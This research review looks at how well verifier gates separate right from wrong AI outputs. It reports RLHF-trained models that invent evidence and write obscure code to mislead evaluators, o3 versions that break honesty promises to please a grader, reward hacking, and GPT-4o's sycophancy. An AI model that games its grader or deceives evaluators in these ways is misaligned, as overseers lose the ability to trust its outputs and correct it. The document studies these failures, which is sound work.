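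The counts only partly fit this explanation. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam (32%) than on GPQA Diamond (15%), as the explanation predicts. But its acceptance of right answers fell from 67% to 25%, which accounts for about 70% of the drop in J. A verifier that accepts what it can't assess should pass unfamiliar right answers too. The explanation still holds if most of the right answers were on topics where Haiku knew enough to object but not enough to be satisfied by the reply.

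In the September paper, Zhang and colleagues call this one possible explanation. They note that testing it would require a record of which claims the verifier challenged, what evidence it received and what it checked. Another test would be to have Haiku answer each question by itself and compare its acceptance rates on the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues also point out that calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are correct. This undercuts the claim by Sedoc and colleagues, in the first paper, that a system could use the gap's collapse to detect, without ground truth, when a task was beyond its verifier's ability.

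Without those labels, a developer can measure how often the verifier accepts answers but can learn little from that rate about whether the gate works. Haiku failed on Humanity's Last Exam while accepting 31% of answers, whereas GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of +46.2 points in GPQA chemistry while accepting only 16%.

### Stronger pairs and different verifiers

The failure on Humanity's Last Exam did not occur with every pair of models. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the gap was positive in seven of eight subject groups, ranging from +14.6 points in physics to +49.1 in mathematics. In engineering it was −24.3 points, but that group has only 25 questions, too few to show a real reversal.

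The physics results show that a lenient gate can still be useful. Gemini accepted 21 of 37 answers, and only 7 of those 21 were right. Its verdicts carried some information because the other 16 answers included a smaller share of right ones, 3 of 16.

The first paper also reported a gap of +4.3 points for a third pair, Claude Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6 as verifier. Zhang and colleagues later found that the records for this pair omit answer changes. Because the records don't show which answers the verifier accepted unchanged, the gap should not count as evidence either way.

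The three pairs differ in both prover and verifier, so comparing them can't show which model made the difference. Sedoc and colleagues did hold the prover fixed in some comparisons, but only on GPQA Diamond:

| Prover | Verifier | Accepted unchanged | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, in the same call | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | +13.6 |
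| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | +32.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5, challenging by default | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | +29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, with retries | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% | +17.3 |

Sonnet was a poor judge of its own arguments. When it argued and judged in a single call, it accepted every answer unless the instructions required it to raise at least one challenge. Even then, its gap was less than half the gap with Haiku, a smaller model, as the judge. Making Haiku more skeptical raised the accuracy of the answers it accepted but left more correct answers among those it did not accept.

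The Gemini comparison is harder to interpret. Sedoc and colleagues attribute the larger gap to GPT-5.5-pro's persistent questioning, which averaged 14.3 rounds per question compared with 1.9 for Flash-Lite. But the GPT-5.5-pro system could make up to six attempts at each question, and it used about 29 model calls instead of 4. The remaining answers had failed repeatedly, which could widen the gap even with the same verifier. The Gemini prover also ended with only 11 wrong answers in one run and 14 in the other, so a few questions could change the result a lot.

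None of these changes reversed a gap. The most informative swap would be to replace Haiku with a stronger verifier while keeping Sonnet as the prover on Humanity's Last Exam. If Haiku's lack of knowledge caused the failure, J should become clearly positive.

### Difficult questions and stronger generators

Studies of ordinary verifiers, which read an answer once and give a verdict, mostly find that they are lenient. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers: When Verification is Harder Than Solving* (2026) reports that language models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same problems. They accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones, and they miss small errors in solutions that are nearly right. Giving them explicit criteria helps.

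These findings show leniency rather than inversion. A verifier that misses small errors treats nearly correct solutions like correct ones, which raises F toward T but doesn't by itself push F above T.

*Variation in Verification* covers a wider range of conditions, using 15 models, mostly open ones from 2024 and 2025, as both generators and verifiers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. As with unit tests, wrong answers from stronger generators were much harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Verifiers also accepted nearly all the correct answers from the strongest generators, so they were extremely lenient but did not favor wrong answers over correct ones.

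One problem shows how consistent reasoning makes the stronger models' errors persuasive. It asks for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B worked out the cases correctly but then included the odd sums in its total, giving a probability of 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, noticed the contradiction, solved the problem itself and rejected the answer. GPT-4o overlooked that 2 + 2 is even but reasoned consistently from there. Qwen2.5-72B accepted its answer, even though it had solved the problem when checking Llama's.

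One reason T fell on harder problems is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they tend to reject a right answer when their own is wrong. On the hardest problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections.

#### A real conditional inversion

On hard language-reasoning problems, which the models solved about 10–30% of the time, the verifiers did worse than chance. The average of T and 1 − F was below 0.5, so J was negative and the verifiers favored wrong answers.

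*Variation in Verification* attributes this to solving and matching. Suppose that a question has k options, and the verifier accepts an answer only if it matches the verifier's own. If the verifier is right with probability s, it accepts right answers at the rate T = s. When it is wrong, it might happen to pick the same wrong option as the generator. If its wrong choices are spread evenly and are independent of the generator's, then

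F = (1 − s) / (k − 1),

which exceeds T exactly when s < 1/k. The gate is therefore inverted when the verifier does worse on the question than random guessing.

If a verifier always gets a three-option question wrong, T is 0 and F is 50%. With ten options, F falls to 11%. In mathematics with free-form answers, two wrong answers seldom match by chance, so F would be close to zero. This fits the results, since the effect appeared in the set that includes three- and four-option questions but not in the ten-option knowledge questions. On hard math problems, the stronger verifiers leveled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%, which corresponds to a J of about 0.3.

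A gate can be inverted even when the verifier is no worse than guessing, if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. If they choose the same option 80% of the time when both are wrong, the gate is inverted when the verifier is right less than about 44% of the time.

This could also explain why Haiku both rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones on Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku and Sonnet are both Anthropic models and may share misconceptions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers are biased toward accepting solutions that resemble their own, and that they help less when the solver's and verifier's solutions are more alike. However, the published counts don't show whether Haiku was matching answers in this way, and it was instructed to judge the reasoning.

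The inversion in *Variation in Verification* also applies to questions grouped by how often models failed them. Such a group probably contains many questions with a tempting wrong option, where matching does the most harm. A verifier could do badly on these questions and still have a positive J over the whole benchmark.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that logic and mathematics problems are easier to verify than those that depend on recalling facts. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar difference on Humanity's Last Exam, with a gap of +49.1 points in mathematics and +17.1 in biology and medicine.

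### Checking proofs step by step

A final answer can be right even if the argument for it is wrong, and a proof has no short answer to compare. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verifiers could check advanced mathematics step by step. It used 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, including some from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong, including any that were carried out correctly but relied on an earlier mistake.

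The researchers then tested 29 verifiers. The table gives the results for some of them, including the three that accepted a larger share of wrong steps than of right ones:

| Verifier | Right steps accepted (T) | Wrong steps accepted (F) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 21.4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 0.12 |
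| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 89.9% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 86.8% | −0.02 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 74.5% | 92.9% | −0.18 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 51.6% | 74.5% | −0.23 |

Weak verifiers usually failed by accepting almost everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held generally. A human grader caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, accepted the step without mentioning the error. Errors from stronger generators were again less obvious. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 38% of its own wrong steps but about 75% of those from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

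Longer reasoning helped much more than repeated quick checks. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high increased its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9. This score rewards both accepting right steps and rejecting wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks made almost no difference.

Pandit and colleagues also found that the three generators usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had gotten right. A generator that accepted all of its own steps would score the same at checking as at solving, because it would agree with the human graders on exactly the steps it got right. Scoring higher at checking is therefore only weak evidence against the finding in *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* that checking is harder than solving.

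Qwen2.5-7B's slightly negative J could be due to chance, but the two Skywork models' values are too far below zero for that to be likely. Both Skywork models are process reward models, which score each step, and the researchers accepted steps that scored above a chosen threshold. They tuned the threshold for a combination of three tasks and found that performance could vary considerably with it, so the size of J, and perhaps its sign, may depend on that choice.

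The grading rule may also contribute. Solutions tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps, and the rule counted every later step that relied on the mistake as wrong. A reward model that gave later steps higher scores would therefore appear to prefer errors. Computing J separately for early and late steps would show whether this is the cause.

The inversion did not carry over to whole solutions. When a solution passed only if the verifier accepted all of its steps, Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 17.6% of correct solutions and 4.1% of wrong ones. These percentages match 3 of 17 and 3 of 73, so they are rough estimates, but they do not suggest that this gate would favor wrong proofs. Qwen2.5-7B and Skywork-PRM-1.5B also had a positive J on whole solutions.

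## Training experiments: what happens when a model learns to pass the gate

T and F depend on the outputs as well as the gate. Training a model against a gate changes its outputs, so a gate that separated right answers from wrong ones well at the start of training may do so badly by the end. In the main experiment with people, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators were much worse at judging a model's answers after the model was trained with RLHF. In one of the three set-ups, the published figures imply that evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones after this training. Later work found serious flaws in how the experiment's models were trained, which limits what we can conclude from the result about ordinary RLHF.

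### How training can invert a gate

The linear polish model shows one way training can lead a gate to favor worse outputs. The gate scores each output as c + b × x, where c is correctness and x is polish. Before training, correct and wrong outputs are equally polished, with an average of zero. With b = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the gate then accepts 69% of the correct outputs and 31% of the wrong ones.

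If training adds two standard deviations of polish to every output, T rises to 99% and F to 93%, which makes the gate nearly useless but doesn't invert it. If training adds two standard deviations to wrong outputs and only half a standard deviation to correct ones, T is 84% and F is 93%, so J is −0.09. Uneven gains like these are plausible because most correct outputs already pass without extra polish, while on questions the model can't answer, only better presentation can increase the reward.

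The other route to an inverted gate doesn't involve polish. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are correct, and the gate accepts 90% of correct outputs. It rejects 300 of the 400 errors and accepts the other 100, so F is 25%. If training corrects all 300 errors that the gate rejects, the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. But the gate accepts every remaining error, so F is now 100%, and filtering lowers accuracy from 90% to 89%. The gate became inverted because training removed all the errors it could detect. A negative J after training is therefore a reason to stop relying on the gate, but it doesn't show that the model got worse.

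Both routes differ from reward-model overoptimization, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) documents this effect. An overoptimized gate scores a model's later, worse outputs above its earlier, better ones. But it might still rank the outputs of any single version of the model correctly, so overoptimization alone doesn't establish a negative J.

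### The experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model trained on a stand-in for human approval would learn to mislead real people. On two tasks, they separately measured whether the model's answers were correct, how human evaluators judged them, and what training reward they received.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the wrong answer with the most votes from earlier readers. A version of Llama-2-7B picked an option and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

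The researchers trained the models with three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest official tests.

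The programming reward imitated the habits of the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between its verdicts and theirs was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 between evaluators.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups had passed a training round that removed careless evaluators. They earned more for correct verdicts, never judged the same question twice, and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. They stated how confident they were that each answer was right, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

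RLHF raised approval by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 in programming. Correctness hardly changed. The evaluators made more mistakes in every set-up:

| Set-up | False-accept rate before | After | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
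| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false-accept rates include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, which makes the comparison fairer because neither version had easier questions. For the reading task, they include only those where both versions also picked the same wrong option, so only the argument for it had changed.

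Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, had a higher error rate after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the increase. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

#### What the wrong outputs looked like

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions were more convincing afterwards. On a question about open-access publishing, where research is free to read, the trained model supported its wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator approved the answer because of them. Before RLHF, the model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, it defended the same option throughout and made subtler logical mistakes.

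When an evaluator wrote three to five tests, wrong programs from the trained model often passed them all, while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator recognized only the original model's program as wrong. That program was divided into clear parts, which made the error easy to find. The trained model's program had nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on their own tests, and the program passed them all. Prover–verifier training for legibility is meant to prevent this.

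A detection method that reads a model's internal activations also failed, doing little better than guessing on these models. It had earlier identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false-accept rate rose much less than it had with the proxy rewards. This suggests that the proxies, rather than reinforcement learning in general, were the main cause of the earlier rise in false accepts. But approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the training did not reward good explanations, and evaluators often marked the model's answers as "unsure". A model can therefore become more accurate without a matching rise in human approval.

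### Did the evaluators come to favor wrong answers?

The experiment did not report T, but the share of wrong verdicts makes it possible to work out the sign of J. Wrong verdicts are either correct outputs rejected or wrong outputs accepted, so their share is

E = p(1 − T) + (1 − p)F,

where p is the share of outputs that are correct. F exceeds T exactly when

E > p(1 − F) + (1 − p)F.

With the task-specific reward, this condition holds if more than about 22% of the answers were correct. With the general reward, the threshold is about 54%. In programming, E was 45.7% and the right-hand side is never below 47.9%, so these numbers do not imply inversion, whatever share of the answers was correct.

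The 22% threshold is easy to meet because the questions had only two options, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. If half of the answers were correct, the formula reduces to J = 1 − 2E. F drops out, which removes most of the worry that it comes from a special set of questions. Under that assumption, J fell from 0.14 before RLHF to −0.17 afterwards.

For the general reward, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, put correctness at about 52% before RLHF and 50% after. They also measured 35% for the programming model before RLHF. These rates give the following estimates, assuming that correctness in programming stayed at 35%:

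| Set-up | Share correct | J before RLHF | J after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 50% (assumed) | 0.14 | −0.17 |
| Reading, general reward | 52%, then 50% | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Programming | 35% | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The gate got worse in all three set-ups. It became inverted in one, ended up close to useless with the general reward, and was still somewhat useful in programming. The programming estimates depend more on F, but the evaluators would have favored wrong programs only if they had accepted fewer than about 36% of all wrong programs, well below the 47.9% measured.

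This is stronger evidence of full inversion in people than any of the experiments with fixed answers gave, but it is one result from 250 questions. The error rate of 58.5% is roughly two to three standard errors above 50%, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The choice of options may also have helped to bring J below zero, because every wrong option had already tempted other readers. The options can't explain the whole change in J, though, since J was positive for the same questions before RLHF.

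### Problems with the training

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment, but found problems when they ran its code. The most serious was that the code cut the reading passages to 482 tokens during training. Some cutting was necessary because Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but the chosen limit was about 8.5 times smaller. They used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified 86–88% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

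The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could not tell whether a quotation was real. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, writing more persuasively was almost the only way to earn more reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

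They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had slipped from about 52% to 50% in the earlier setup. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened passages and the reward model without a passage, accuracy stayed near chance. The earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur, so it depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

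For the programming tasks, the code truncated roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read.

Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real reviewers often lack the time to read a long source and a reward model without the passage imitates that. This is a reasonable defense of the reward model. It is a weaker defense of shortening the passages given to the model being trained, since a company that wants correct answers would normally let its model read the full text.

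The evaluators saw the passages and misjudged the answers anyway, so the inversion is evidence that people under time pressure can favor wrong answers when a model has learned to argue without knowing the truth. Given the critique, however, it isn't evidence that RLHF usually produces such a model.

The corrected experiment did not include human judgments of the model's answers. The model was right 72% of the time, but its errors could have been more convincing than the original model's, as in the example where training removes only the errors that a gate catches. Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the task-specific set-up, the only one with a clearly negative J, although its reward model had the same flaw.

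*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a related effect in other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. The ratings were not split by whether a response was accurate, so these results don't show that evaluators preferred the misleading responses. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that research on deception and sycophancy in language models needs more robust datasets and better tests of cause and effect.

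Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for ordinary users' feedback has led to misleading behavior in real products, a concern that GPT-4o's April 2025 update made widely known. But they object to treating this experiment as a measure of how strong the effect is when a company trains on hired annotators' ratings.

### One weak verifier used for selection and for training

A gate with a given J can do much more damage in one use than in another. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested this by degrading a single verifier and using it both to choose among answers and to train a model.

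Hou trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The original verifier compared each answer with the reference answer. Hou made two weaker versions. One reversed a fixed share of the verdicts at random, and the other checked only that the response had the required format.

A verifier that reverses a share ε of verdicts has T = 1 − ε and F = ε, so J = 1 − 2ε. Before training, the format check passed practically all of the model's correct answers but also about 93% of its wrong ones, so its J was about 0.07.

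| Verifier | J | Accuracy when selecting from 32 answers | Accuracy after training (one figure per run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Exact | 1 | 77.2% | 44.4% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.8 | 53.1% | 42.1%, 45.9% |
| 30% reversed | 0.4 | 28.7% | see below |
| 50% reversed | 0 | 21.1% | – |
| Format only | 0.07 | 21.3% | 26.0%, 22.5% |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so each is comparable only with its own first row. Reversing 10% of verdicts removed 43% of the gain from selection but had no measurable effect on training. For the 30% verifier, Hou had results only from a separate validation set. Accuracy on that set rose from 42.3% to 48.1% in one run and 50.1% in the other after 60 training steps, compared with 51.7% for the exact verifier.

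Verifier errors hurt selection most on hard questions. If only one of 32 answers is correct, a verifier that reverses 10% of verdicts will probably accept it, but will also accept about three of the 31 wrong ones. An answer picked at random from those accepted is right only about 27% of the time. Training, by contrast, does not require choosing a single answer, and random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts.

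Hou also gives a mathematical reason. For any yes-or-no gate, the average reward for an output is

F + J × c,

where c is again 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates eight answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, therefore makes no difference. Hou concludes that GRPO, together with an optimizer that adjusts for the size of its updates, exactly removes the average effect of reversed verdicts.

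That claim is a little too strong, because reversals change individual rewards as well as the average. If all eight answers are correct, the exact verifier gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the group. But one reversed verdict would push the model away from a correct answer. Hou treats this extra variation as a secondary harm that grows with the error rate, which fits the weaker results at a 30% error rate.

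The same formula shows that the protection ends when J is negative. Wrong answers then earn a higher average reward than correct ones, and dividing by the standard deviation can't change that, so GRPO doesn't prevent the takeover by wrong answers that Rad and colleagues derived.

Random reversals are also much less harmful than the mistakes of real gates. They follow no pattern, so a model can't learn to cause them. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording makes the same mistake whenever that wording appears, and training can exploit it. The format check comes closer to this case. The model learned to produce the right format in 97% of its responses, which earned nearly the maximum reward, while its accuracy improved by only 4 to 8 points. Even this gate was not inverted. Once nearly every response passes, T and F are both close to 100%, so the gate provides almost no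 further training signal.

### Models that side with their grader

In Hou's experiment, the model could discover only by trial and error what the verifier rewarded. A more capable model may work out what its grader rewards and aim for it directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested for this. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

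This behavior is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader acts the same as one that tries to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards that. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Any difference in behavior between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows. Putting this information in training documents instead of the prompt made the model less likely to recognize a test.

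One test had the model promise to be honest and then made it choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did with documents describing a grader that rewards task completion. A broader comparison used harmless coding-style choices across 14 evaluations. The models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other.

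Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift toward the grader's preferences was 33 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests to raise its reward.

Højmark and colleagues did not measure how well any gate tells correct outputs from wrong ones, so their results give no direct evidence about J. But they are relevant to how J might change. A model that answers questions as well as it can will only accidentally make errors that the gate misses. If it instead follows what it believes the gate rewards, its accepted outputs will include more of these errors as its beliefs about the gate become more accurate. The models in these experiments learned about the gate from the documents, though, whereas in ordinary training a model has to infer how the gate works from rewards and from clues in the task.

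The o3 versions were also not products. Safety training might reduce the tendency, but Højmark and colleagues take seriously the possibility that it only teaches a model what graders reward in the situations the training covers.

For current systems, the evidence points in both directions. The models that Wen and colleagues trained had 7 billion parameters and usually couldn't see the text they were asked about. Today's models can read far longer passages and are right much more often, so bluffing helps them less often. But they are also better able to work out how a grader judges, and the errors that remain after long training are the ones that earlier gates failed to catch. To tell which effect is larger, researchers would have to measure how often people accept right and wrong answers from a current frontier model at successive stages of its training, and none of these experiments did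 that.

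## Observations of gates in use

Companies, websites, software projects and scientific conferences already use review gates on a large scale. In the cases below, reviewers clearly approved some poor outputs, but nobody has shown that any of these gates accepted a larger share of bad outputs than of good ones. The best measurements come from software, where researchers also checked some of the rejected outputs, and they show that the gate was lenient but useful.

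### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

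The gate was OpenAI's launch review, which had several parts:

- Offline tests covered skills such as math and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. They seemed to like it.
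- Expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, gave the only warning. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy.

OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same ratings. If users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and the test then counts the change as an improvement. OpenAI believes that several changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably contributed to the shift. Its shorter first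 account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The launch was a false accept, since the review favored the new version and OpenAI later judged the old one better. That judgment has support beyond hindsight, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

One bad launch can't establish inversion, though. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. To calculate T and F for its launch review, OpenAI would need to know how the other updates turned out and whether the candidates it rejected were worse.

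User ratings might be conditionally inverted in some conversations, such as when a person wants approval for a bad plan. OpenAI says only that ratings can sometimes favor more agreeable answers. It also says they are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The expert testers were right to be uneasy in this episode, but that doesn't prove they are a better gate. If they find most new versions slightly off, they would have given the same warning about good updates.

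OpenAI then changed its launch review. It promised to block launches over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes should lower the false-accept rate. They could also lower the true-accept rate, because testers may find a good update odd as well.

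### Public voting on LMArena

Users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) vote between pairs of answers, and the site combines their votes into a public ranking of models. The voters therefore act as a gate for both single answers and whole models.

In August 2024, the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, estimated how much length and formatting affected the ranking. Without this adjustment, the site used the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a version that adds style, so that the predicted chance of model A beating model B is

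1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g × z)),

where s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is the weight that voters give to style. LMSYS used four style features, each with its own weight: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the two answers' total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500.

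Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. For two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length on the normalized scale raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The same advantage in lists raises it to only 51%.

Some models' ranks changed a lot once LMSYS adjusted for style:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
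|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These shifts suggest that style influenced the votes, as it influences the scores of many reward models. They don't show that voters preferred wrong answers, because LMSYS did not check which answers were correct. LMSYS also warned that length and quality may be correlated. A longer answer to a reasoning question may include the steps that led to a correct result, and adjusting for length would then remove some of the credit the model deserved.

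In April 2025, Arena added emoji and tone to the adjustment, using an AI model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Preferring a particular tone is therefore not always a mistake.

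#### Do voters prefer less accurate answers?

The best evidence on this point is an audit that Arena published in 2026. AI agents with web search estimated the probability that each of more than 2 million factual claims was true. The claims came from about 130,000 ordinary comparisons and 40,000 comparisons between models that could search the web. About 87% of the claims in the ordinary comparisons and 89% of those in the search comparisons were true.

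Models that voters liked more tended to be slightly more accurate, although the correlation was weak. This is evidence against full inversion at the level of models. Arena also found that most of the top-ranked models lose points when accuracy counts for more in the ranking. This would happen with almost any measure only loosely related to the votes, because some models reach the top through qualities that the measure ignores and tend to stand out less on it. The drop is therefore little evidence that voters favor errors.

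A correlation across models can still hide a problem in individual votes. An accurate model might win often because it is more helpful, even if voters usually choose the less accurate answer when two answers are equally helpful. Arena has both the vote and the accuracy estimates for each audited comparison, so it could calculate how often voters picked the less accurate answer. That figure would need careful interpretation, because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims, and a voter who prefers a helpful answer with one small error to a refusal is not necessarily choosing badly.

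Surge AI, a company that sells data labeled by people, is much more critical of the site. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has nearly twice the area. That vote was clearly a false accept. But Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes or decided which answers were better. Even if all its judgments were correct, 52% is too close to 50% in a sample of 500 to show that voters preferred worse answers. It would suggest that the votes carried almost no information about which answers were better.

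#### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed Meta had released this version to the public, but the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to optimize for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version also dropped in the ranking when LMArena adjusted for style, emoji and tone.

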